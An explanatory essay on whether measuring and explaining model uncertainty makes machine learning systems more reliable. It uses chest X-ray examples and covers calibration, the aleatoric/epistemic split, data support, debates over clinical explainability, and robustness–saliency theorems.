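# Explainability and robustness in machine learning: can measuring and explaining uncertainty make systems more reliable?

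## Explanation, robustness, uncertainty and data support

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A model that reads chest X-rays is trained on many thousands of past scans, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then take a new scan and return a probability for each finding. Such models can approach the accuracy of radiologists on scans like those they were trained on, but they can also fail badly on scans from another hospital, with no outward sign of error.

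Three research fields deal with this weakness. Explainability research tries to show people why a model gave an output. Robustness research tries to keep models performing well when their inputs change. Uncertainty quantification measures how far to trust each output. Some researchers argue that the three belong together, and that a system will fail less often if it reports how uncertain it is, explains why, and shows how well its training data support a prediction.

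### Explanations

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output. One common kind, feature attribution, scores each input feature's contribution to the output. On an X-ray, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map, which might highlight the lower left lung when the output is "pneumonia". A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have returned "no finding" if that part of the lung had been clear. Explanation by example shows labeled training scans that resemble the new one or that most influenced the output.

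A radiologist can study explanations of a model's output and still not know whether the output is right. A heat map may highlight the lung even when the diagnosis is wrong, and it may look the same whether the training data included thousands of similar patients or none. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán et al., 2021) therefore treats uncertainty as a separate thing to disclose, alongside the reasons for a prediction. Uncertainty can also be explained with an uncertainty attribution, which scores input features by their contribution to the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. On an X-ray, it might highlight a blurred corner or a pacemaker that hides part of the lung.

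An explanation of any kind reduces failures only when a person or a rule acts on it. The system improves when a radiologist overrides a bad output, for example, or an engineer corrects the faulty labels behind it. Without such action, the reader is better informed but the model errs as often as before.

### Robustness and reliability

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs are noisy, shifted or deliberately altered. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and found the concept ill-defined. Most of the work studies either natural changes or attacks.

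Noise is the simplest natural change, as when a weak exposure makes an X-ray grainy. Distribution shift is broader and covers any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, such as a new scanner or an older group of patients. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, measured its effect. They trained seven types of neural network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. One of them, a ResNet-50, learned from scans taken at a US government research hospital in Maryland. On new scans from the same collection, it caught 81% of the positive findings and correctly cleared 76% of the negatives, averaged over six categories. On scans from a Boston hospital, with the same decision thresholds, it flagged almost everybody, catching 99.9% of the positives but clearing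 only 0.1% of the negatives.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Tocchetti and colleagues describe the usual measures of how large the alteration is: the number of pixels changed, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker searches within a limit on one of these measures for the most harmful alteration, so a model that performs well on grainy scans may still fail on adversarial examples.

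According to Tocchetti and colleagues, some researchers use explanation methods to make models more robust, others test whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly, and others study whether methods that increase robustness make a model harder or easier to understand. Only the first group directly aims to reduce failures.

Reliability is how rarely a whole system, including its rules for abstaining and the people who use it, acts on a wrong output. A fragile model can therefore be part of a reliable system. Suppose a hypothetical hospital runs its model on 1,000 scans, 800 from its own scanner, where the model errs on 5%, and 200 from a new scanner, where it errs on 40%. If the hospital acts on every output, it acts on 40 + 80 = 120 mistakes. Suppose it instead refers a scan to a radiologist whenever the model's uncertainty is high, which is called selective prediction.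 If it refers 190 of the new-scanner scans and 50 of the others, the scans it doesn't refer might include 4 errors from the new scanner and 20 from the old one. If the radiologist errs on 5% of the 240 referrals, that adds 12 mistakes, for a total of 36 instead of 120.

The model is no more robust than before, since it would still get 40% of the new-scanner images wrong. The gain comes entirely from the uncertainty score being high on images the model tends to get wrong, and it requires a radiologist to read 240 images. If the score had been low on the new-scanner images, the rule would have referred almost none of them and missed most of the errors.

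So the uncertainty score has to be accurate, and the usual test is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives scans an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80% of them show pneumonia. A common summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. Bhatt and colleagues consider a diagnostic system that calls a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Underconfidence wastes the doctor's time on cases the system had right, while overconfidence leads to patients getting treatment they do not need or missing treatment they do.

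Calibration is easy to overinterpret. A model that ignores the scan and gives every patient the average rate of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. Calibration is also a property of averages over a given population, so a model calibrated in Maryland may not be calibrated in Boston. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, conformal prediction, as a layer on top of any classifier that returns a set of candidate answers containing the true one with high probability.

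### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A single number for uncertainty does not show its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A faint shadow may be early pneumonia in one patient and a little fluid in another, and if the two images look alike, more images of the same kind will not help tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. A model trained on adults has high epistemic uncertainty about a child's scan, even if a paediatric radiologist would find the scan easy to read.

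As Bhatt and colleagues point out, the probabilities that an ordinary classifier returns reflect only aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, practitioners often train an ensemble of several models for the same task, which differ, for instance, in their random starting values. The models tend to agree where training scans are plentiful, because they have all had to fit the same evidence, but can disagree where scans are sparse, so their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The measure is coarse because the ensembles are small. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles of neural networks to between five and ten members.

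The standard way to turn disagreement into numbers uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For classes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1. With two classes it peaks at 1 bit, when both have probability 0.5. For an ensemble, one first averages the members' probabilities and takes the entropy of that average, which gives the total uncertainty. The total then splits exactly in two:

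total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average of the ensemble members' entropies and represents the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy, and represents the epistemic part. It is the expected number of bits learned about the answer by finding out which member is correct, so it is zero when all members predict the same probabilities.

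Suppose two models each estimate the probability of pneumonia. If both give 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and the total stay the same, but each model's own entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. So about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and the other 0.53 are epistemic. The table adds three more pairs.

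| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows need different remedies. In the first, the scan itself may be ambiguous and the patient may need another test. In the second, more training scans of this kind might resolve the uncertainty. If a system reported only the total uncertainty, its users could not distinguish these cases.

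In the 0.6 and 0.4 row, the two models favour opposite diagnoses, yet the epistemic part almost vanishes because neither model is confident. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list this as one of the measure's known faults, since it stays low when the members' predictions are diffuse but distinct. The 0.99 row shows a risk with ensembles in general. If both models have learned the same mistake from the same data, they agree, and the formula returns almost no uncertainty of either kind.

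Researchers dispute the split itself, as the last row of the table illustrates. Suppose training has ruled out all but two models, one certain of pneumonia and the other certain of its absence. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Position* that people who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement call this the maximum, and mutual information gives a full bit. People who define it by the number of models that remain possible call it nearly the minimum, since only two are left. Wimmer and colleagues take the second side. They compare the two-model case with complete ignorance, where every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and object that ignorance gets the lower epistemic score, which works out at about 0.28 bits. They concede that uncertainty about the diagnosis itself, which is what matters to a doctor who has to decide today, may well be the same in both cases.

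The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the textbook case of pure randomness. The faint shadow on the X-ray is likewise ambiguous only while the X-ray is the sole input. Adding a blood test removes some of the "irreducible" uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes of added measurements in general. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split a modelling convention. Kirchhof and colleagues, who are among its sharper critics, still find the two terms useful for conveying what a method is meant to do, provided that authors define them each time. Whether the two numbers separate on real data is an empirical question.

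### Uncertainty in the dataset

Labels in medical imaging are often wrong, though the discussion so far has treated them as correct. The public chest X-ray collections contain hundreds of thousands of scans, too many to label by hand, so their builders used software to extract labels from the radiologists' written reports. The software makes mistakes with negation. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report with the finding "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled "pneumonia".

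To see how common wrong labels are, Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 scans from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. For pneumonia labels in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, one radiologist agreed with 35% and the other with 15%. The sample held equal numbers of each category, which over-represented the difficult ones, so these figures are not error rates for the whole collections. But the software was mostly at fault, since in 64 of the 70 CheXpert cases where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the original report was consistent with the radiologist's reading.

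Disagreement among annotators is a different problem, because there may be no correct label to restore. The same two radiologists disagreed on about 20% of the scans. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how five radiologists independently labelled the 500 scans in CheXpert's test set. All five marked atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, as present in 32 scans and absent in 200, so they disagreed on more than half. Labels can also conflict within a single radiologist's report. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from the "findings" section of a report with labels from its "impression" section and finds an average kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

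The third source is sparse data on some groups or regions. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, patients under 40 make up 6.3% of the scans that Rafferty and Rajan used. Their model scored an AUROC of 0.68 on these patients and 0.97 on patients aged 40 to 64. (AUROC is the chance that a scan with the finding gets a higher score than a scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) Rafferty and Rajan attribute this gap to under-representation, which is plausible for the youngest patients. But under-representation cannot fully explain the differences between groups. The model scored only 0.82 on patients over 65, although they make up 63% of the collection, twice the share of the middle group.

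*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) classifies wrong labels and annotator disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, and training gaps and class imbalance as epistemic uncertainty. This fits the definitions, since more scans labelled by the same faulty software would not help. Better labels would still reduce the errors, so here too "irreducible" means only that more data of the same kind would not help. It matters more for reliability that a model's uncertainty estimate may not reflect any of these problems. If the software records "no pneumonia" as "pneumonia" consistently enough, every member of an ensemble can learn the error and repeat it with high confidence.

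### Data support

Data support is the extent to which the training data contain similar cases with the same label as the prediction. A simple way to estimate it is to retrieve the training scans closest to the new one, check how close they are, and count how many have the predicted label.

Confidence differs from data support because a trained model computes it from its learned parameters, without going back to the training scans. The model produces an output for every possible input, and nothing ensures that its confidence will be low for inputs far from the training data. Suppose it gives a child's scan a 97% probability of pneumonia, but the training set holds only two remotely similar scans, neither of them with pneumonia. Confidence is then high, with almost no support. For an adult, the model might give 60%, with 400 close matches, of which 240 are labelled "pneumonia". Confidence is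 modest in this case, but the evidence is ample and mixed.

Data support is close to one definition of epistemic uncertainty that Kirchhof and colleagues review, which equates uncertainty with distance from well-covered regions of the training data. That definition usually counts nearby inputs whatever their labels, but data support also depends on whether the labels match the prediction. A scan in a well-covered region can therefore have poor support if its neighbours have a different diagnosis from the one predicted.

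Data support is less reliable when the dataset has faults. Forty close matches labelled "pneumonia" are weak evidence if the labelling software misread most of the reports. Support also depends on how similarity is measured. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which of the four collections a scan came from, and it achieved a sensitivity of 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scans evidently contain strong clues about where they were made. A careless measure of similarity could therefore retrieve forty patients because they were scanned on the same machine as the new patient, even if they don't have the same disease.

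## Why explaining uncertainty might make a system more robust

A hospital that knew why its model was uncertain about a scan could choose what to do next. It might send a child's scan to a paediatric radiologist, because the training set held so few children, and order a blood test for an adult whose faint shadow could mean two things. The argument for explaining uncertainty generalises from cases like these. It has four premises and a conclusion:

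1. Many of a model's failures occur on inputs with weak data support or ambiguous labels.
2. Software can measure these conditions for a new input, before anyone knows the right answer.
3. An explanation shows which condition holds for that input.
4. Each condition has its own remedy. Where support is weak, the system can abstain and its developers can collect more data. Where annotators made mistakes, developers can relabel, and where the input itself is ambiguous, someone can add a measurement.
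5. So if people or software apply the right remedies, the system fails less often.

Bhatt and colleagues describe most of these steps but never combine them into one argument. They write that more data from sparse regions reduces epistemic uncertainty, that a more reliable clinical test can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and that a system can use selective prediction, which they call a reject option.

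The conclusion is about reliability more than robustness, because abstaining doesn't change the model. Only retraining on new data or corrected labels can change how it performs on scans from a new machine.

### The weakest premise

Premise 1 is true of many failures but not all. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The records behind this were accurate. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. The data need not have looked sparse or ambiguous, so an uncertainty score could easily have stayed low.

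Premise 2 has a circularity problem. The uncertainty score usually comes from the same model as the prediction, or from several models trained on the same data, so it can fail on the same unfamiliar inputs. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that better measurement of epistemic uncertainty would make AI more robust, but they criticise most current methods. They say that ensembles require too much computation for large models and that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. They prefer models that return a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but an unknown deck may contain duplicates or jokers, and a single number cannot show the difference between the two decks. Deep k-nearest neighbours takes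 another approach, checking each prediction against the training examples, and is the most direct attempt to combine explanation, uncertainty and robustness in one method.

Premise 4 is sound, though some remedies come too late for the current case. Collecting more children's scans, for example, will only help future patients. Bhatt and colleagues also note that diverse data can be hard to collect.

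Premise 3 is the weakest because it requires everything that premise 2 does and more. A score can rank scans well by their risk of error without indicating the cause. To identify the cause, the measurements have to separate sparse data from ambiguity on real scans, and the explanation has to report the result faithfully. Many kinds of explanation don't show the cause. For example, a heat map that attributes uncertainty to the lower left lung looks the same whether the training set contains too few scans with the pattern found there or hundreds with conflicting diagnoses.

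Explanations also contain errors. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that most explanation methods are statistical tools, so users should examine their outputs instead of taking them as true. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives the example of LIME, a popular feature attribution method. LIME makes random variations of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The ranking of the most important features can change depending on which variations LIME makes and how many.

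How accurate an explanation has to be depends on what the hospital would do without it. Suppose a system flags 200 scans as uncertain, 100 because the training data lack similar patients and 100 because the image is ambiguous. The hospital can afford one remedy per scan. A radiologist's reading leaves errors in 5% of the unfamiliar scans and 30% of the ambiguous ones, while a blood test does the reverse. If the hospital sends all 200 scans to the radiologist, 5 + 30 = 35 errors remain. Now suppose an explanation names the right cause with probability q, whichever the cause is, and the hospital follows it. The expected number of errors is

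200 × [0.05q + 0.30(1 − q)] = 60 − 50q

With q = 0.9, 15 errors remain. With q = 0.5, 35 remain, so the hospital might as well have ignored the explanation.

When one cause is much more common than the other, the explanation must be right more often to be useful. If 160 of the 200 scans are unfamiliar and 40 are ambiguous, sending them all to the radiologist leaves 8 + 12 = 20 errors. The explanation improves on that only if q is above 0.8, which in this example is how often a guess that always names the more common cause would be right. If the hospital has only one remedy, such as referral, even a perfect explanation of the cause prevents no errors, because the score alone determines which scans to refer.

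### Three ways an explanation could help

When a system explains its uncertainty, a user can rely on it more selectively, accepting its output in some cases and overriding it in others. Bhatt and colleagues say that the aim should be appropriate trust, not more trust. A radiologist's trust, for example, should match the model's overall competence and also vary with its competence from case to case. They treat calibration as a precondition. They also concede that researchers know little about how people use aleatoric as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, so there is little evidence that users who are told the cause of the uncertainty would choose the matching remedy. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations can even do harm by making wrong predictions harder to recognise.

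A developer can use explanations to repair the model or its data. Bhatt and colleagues outline a procedure for under-represented groups, in which the developer assembles a validation set that matches the patients the hospital expects to see and checks it for high epistemic uncertainty. If there is any, the developer works out which groups the training set lacks and collects more data on them. Explanations are easier to use here than at the bedside because a developer can pool hundreds of them, and random errors in single explanations tend to cancel out, though systematic errors do not. The Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) notes that engineers tracking down malfunctions may need different kinds of explanation than users do.

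The system can also act on the uncertainty signal automatically, without a person reading it. Bhatt and colleagues describe the standard rule from decision theory: take the action with the lowest expected loss. Their breast cancer example treats a missed cancer as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of cancer, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore report cancer whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%.

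A reject option adds a third action, such as referral to a doctor. Suppose that referral carries a loss of 0.5 on the same scale and always produces the right answer. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to report "healthy" when p is below 0.5%, report "cancer" when it is above 50%, and refer everyone in between. This policy depends heavily on calibration. If the model returns 0.4% for patients whose true risk is 2%, the system will clear them all at an expected loss of 2 each, four times the loss from referral. The policy does not depend on explanation, because the cause of the uncertainty matters to an automatic rule only if the rule can choose between remedies, for example by requesting a sharper image in one case and a radiologist in another.

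Users sometimes have no time to read an explanation. Hamon and colleagues recount the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car's software classified the pedestrian alternately as a vehicle and as an unknown static object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact. It located the bicycle in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. An explanation on the dashboard would not have helped, but software that treated the changing labels as a sign of uncertainty might have slowed the car. Developers might also have discovered earlier that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing.

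An explanation that leads to none of these actions only informs people, but it may still help, for instance, a patient who wants to contest a decision.

### A comparison that separates informing from improving

To find out whether an explanation improves reliability, researchers can show the same cases and predictions to four groups of users. The first group sees only the prediction. The second also sees an uncertainty score, and the third sees the score with an explanation. The fourth sees the score with an explanation taken from a different case, which looks as convincing as a real one but contains no information about the case in front of the user.

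Such an experiment should count how often people act on a wrong output. Every group must refer the same number of cases, because a group could otherwise avoid the model's errors by referring everything. The table shows three possible patterns of results, using invented numbers of wrong outputs that people acted on per 1,000 cases.

| What users see besides the prediction | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
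|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Score | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Score and explanation | 55 | 55 | 80 |
| Score and scrambled explanation | 70 | 55 | 80 |

In pattern A, the content of the explanation prevents 15 errors. In pattern B, the explanation seems to help just as much, but a scrambled explanation seems to help equally. Perhaps users slow down when there is more on the screen, in which case a reminder to look twice would work just as well. Without the scrambled group, patterns A and B would look identical. In pattern C, any explanation makes people too trusting, which cancels part of the benefit of the score.

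Such experiments need a lot of data. Distinguishing 70 errors per 1,000 decisions from 55, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, requires about 4,100 independent decisions in each group. Opinions are much easier to collect. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) describes a survey in which people without expertise ranked several ways of presenting a self-driving car's confidence in its decisions. Participants found the confidence level alone least useful and preferred it with general information about earlier situations. This compares a score with a score plus explanation, but it measures what people like, and the same ranking is compatible with Pattern C.

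The scrambled control also works for developers and automatic rules. Two teams could repair copies of the same model, one using real explanations and the other scrambled ones, and then compare the repaired models' failures on new data. For an automatic rule, a computer can shuffle the stated causes among the flagged cases and run the rule again, which takes almost no effort.

### What supporters claim

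Bhatt and colleagues argue that uncertainty can help developers build fairer models and help people make better decisions and trust models appropriately. They do not claim that displaying a model's uncertainty makes the model harder to fool.

Baker and Xiang go much further, calling explainability the foundation of every pillar of responsible AI, including robustness, and saying that responsible AI could not exist without it. Their section on robustness relies mainly on four studies, only one of which used explanations to make a model more robust. Another introduced a heat-map method whose maps stay stable as noise increases, which makes the explanations more reliable but not the model. A third found that networks trained to resist attacks produce heat maps closer to a target map, so robustness improved the explanations rather than the reverse. The fourth measured robustness but did not increase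 it, scoring models by how far an input has to change, on average, before the output changes.

The remaining study is direct evidence for the developer's route. Researchers trained a network to detect malware, using adversarial examples, and then computed SHAP scores, a kind of feature attribution based on game theory. They built a second adversarial dataset from the input features and their scores, and trained the final network on it. This network was more accurate on unseen data than one trained with the usual adversarial methods alone. Baker and Xiang mention no control with shuffled scores, which would show whether the improvement came from the explanations or just from the extra round of training. The SHAP scores also explained predictions, not uncertainty, so the result does not directly show whether explaining uncertainty would help.

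Hamon and colleagues describe explainability as "of paramount importance" for assessing a model's reliability and its exposure to failures. Because this claim is about assessment, it fits the developer's route best. They also recommend standard methods for determining where a model is fit for use, given its training data, which comes close to requiring developers to measure data support. The report states that it does not represent Commission policy.

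Manchingal and colleagues present lower confidence on hard inputs as a gain in robustness. They compare a standard image classifier with an uncertainty-aware version on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. The standard network mislabelled a pelican with 87% confidence and a pug with 95%. The uncertainty-aware network also mislabelled both, but with 4% and 33% confidence. A system that abstains at low confidence would avoid both of these errors, so reliability could improve. However, the uncertainty-aware network is no more robust on these two photographs, because it still cannot recognise either animal.

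### Harmful interactions

Even if each method works alone, the methods may interfere with one another. Cresswell reviews five properties people want from AI systems (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification) and looks for ways that work on one can harm another. The table lists the harms among the three properties that matter here. Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

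| Method | What it can harm | How |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Explanations | Outside image data, the model's behaviour can become harder to explain, and explanations less faithful to it |
| Feature attribution | Robustness | An attacker can change the explanation while the prediction stays the same |
| Adversarial training | Uncertainty estimates | Overall uncertainty rises and prediction sets grow, even for unaltered inputs |
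| Conformal prediction | Robustness | An attacker can make the sets miss the true answer or grow too large to be useful |
| Feature attribution | Uncertainty estimates | An explanation of a doubtful prediction can give a false sense of confidence |
| Conformal prediction | Explanations | It is harder to explain a set of several answers than a single one |

The attacks on conformal prediction succeed because its guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to set it up. An attacker can break that assumption with changes too small for a person to see.

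Some of these harms weaken the argument more than others. If an attacker alters only the explanation, the predictions stay as accurate as before, and the damage is limited to people and rules that act on the explanation. The effect of adversarial training on uncertainty is more serious for a hospital, because larger prediction sets mean that it refers more scans that the model would have classified correctly. False confidence is worse still, because it could reverse the effect that explanations are meant to have on users. It arises when an explanation covers the prediction but not the uncertainty, so explaining the uncertainty might prevent it.

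Cresswell deliberately looked only for negative interactions and acknowledges that positive ones exist. Cresswell infers that harms are common because they appeared for every pair of properties, even within a narrow selection of methods. This is good evidence that developers should check for them. But a search for harms alone cannot show whether a combination of methods does more harm than good, and Cresswell does not weigh the size of these six harms against the benefits.

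### Validation or explanation

In medicine, the main objection to explanation is that validation matters more, meaning tests of how accurate a system is on real patients and preferably of whether it improves their health. The philosopher Alex London argued this in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, and they name London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing quite how it stabilises mood, because trials show that it works. London holds that opaque models are not radically different, and that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

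Caruana and colleagues took the asthma case as a reason to prefer a model that people can read and correct, even if it is somewhat less accurate. London replies that the network's estimates of the risk of death under standard care were right, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different decision, such as who needs treatment most, without testing the network on that decision.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Doctors often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. The paper recommends rigorous validation on diverse groups of patients instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that many approved medical devices use opaque models, so requiring explanations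 would in practice mean adding a second model to explain the first.

These sceptics mostly reject explanations for users. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a talk in which Ghassemi accepted them for developers, recommending their use to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply most directly in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, calling the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also think that Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch of pixels may or may not mean that the model has recognised a kidney, but if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that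 is sensible. Their claims have become more cautious since the 2022 preprint, which called explainability "our main tool against loss of control". The published version calls it "a useful tool".

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, question whether more accurate models always lead to better health. Doctors may ignore or misuse the output of an accurate model they don't understand, so patients could sometimes be better off with a less accurate model that their doctors do understand. This is possible, but it is a prediction about how people behave and needs to be tested in the same kind of trial that London asks for.

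Distribution shift is the strongest reason to doubt that validation is enough. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that a drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model's accuracy may not carry over to another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left it unable to grade many images. Blackman and Veerapen answer that openness about how developers built and tested a model would expose this problem, and that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data. They add that a wrong output can come with an explanation that looks rational.

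They are right about explanations of predictions, but their answer also implies that data support matters. Validation measures average performance on the patients tested, so someone still has to judge whether a new patient resembles them. A doctor who compares ages and ethnicities is roughly estimating data support, but that comparison would have missed the bad lighting in Thailand. An automatic measure might have detected it, though this would need to be validated on images from hospitals not used in training. An explanation of the uncertainty would also have to be shown to reduce errors more than the score does alone.

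## What mathematical results establish

The proven link between explanation and robustness runs mostly from robustness to explanation, which is the less useful direction. Models that resist small changes to their inputs tend to have clearer heat maps, but a clearer heat map does not imply that a model is robust. Other theorems limit how much an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, or guarantee how often a set of candidate diagnoses contains the right one. These theorems depend on assumptions, most of which can fail when a model is used in a new hospital or attacked.

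### Robust models have clearer gradients

Many heat maps start from the gradient. If a model gives an input x the score f(x), the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each feature, which in an image is a pixel. The gradient often looks like random noise for an ordinary image network, but it tends to show the object's outline for a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain this with a quantity they call alignment:

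α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

The numerator is the sum of each feature multiplied by its entry in the gradient, and the denominator is the length of the gradient. Alignment is high when the gradient resembles the input, as when the shape of a dog in a photograph reappears in its heat map.

For a linear classifier, alignment and robustness are the same number. Let f(x) = w · x, and let the classifier choose one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so that the decision boundary is the set of points where w · x = 0. An attacker who wants to reach the boundary has to add a change e that cancels the score, with w · e = −w · x. Among changes of a given length, the one that moves the score most points along w, and it moves the score by ‖e‖‖w‖. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

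‖e‖ = |w · x| / ‖w‖

The gradient of w · x is w at every point, so substituting w for ∇f(x) in the definition of alignment gives the same expression.

Take w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the alignment is 2. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. It lies √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 away from x.

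Alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary once the score contains a constant. Suppose a programmer adds 1 to both features and subtracts 7 from the score to compensate. The input becomes (3, 2) and the score is 9 + 8 − 7 = 10, as before. Every decision is the same and the boundary is still 2 away, but the alignment is now 17/5 = 3.4. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on how the software encodes an image.

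Deep networks have such constants in every layer. Most are also linear only in patches. Within a patch, the score is the gradient times the input plus a constant, and both the gradient and the constant change at the patch's edge. Etmann and colleagues prove that the distance to the boundary, estimated from the current patch, is at most the alignment plus a term that grows with the constant. With more than two classes, the alignment and the distance can differ further, because the boundary depends on the difference between the scores of the top class and the runner-up, while an ordinary heat map shows only the gradient of the top class's score.

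They tested the link on 16 networks trained on handwritten digits and a series trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They had made these networks robust to varying degrees by penalising large gradients. The more robust networks had higher median alignment in both cases, although the increase levelled off for digits. Within a single network, digit images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary, but there was no visible correlation for ImageNet images. A clear gradient on a complex image is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust, and no evidence of how easily someone could flip that particular prediction.

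### Sensitivity off the data manifold

A later account does not rely on the resemblance between gradient and input. Real images make up only a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, which researchers picture as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along this surface turns one plausible scan into another, while moving off it adds speckle or patterns that no scanner would produce. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that a model's gradient lies along the surface exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to noise that points off it.

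A small noise vector u changes the score by about ∇f(x) · u. If the noise is random and equally strong in every direction, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The part of the noise that points off the surface on which the data lie affects the score only through the part of the gradient that also points off it. So the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from off-surface noise equals the off-surface share of the squared gradient. If the data lie along the first axis and the gradient is (3, 4), both shares are 16/25, or 64%.

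Srinivas and colleagues also explain why training for robustness might produce this property. Such training usually penalises sensitivity equally in all directions, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. It can lose sensitivity off the surface with little effect on that ability. They acknowledge that they have not proved this explanation, or their further hypothesis that people find a gradient clear when it covers only the parts of the image that carry information about the class.

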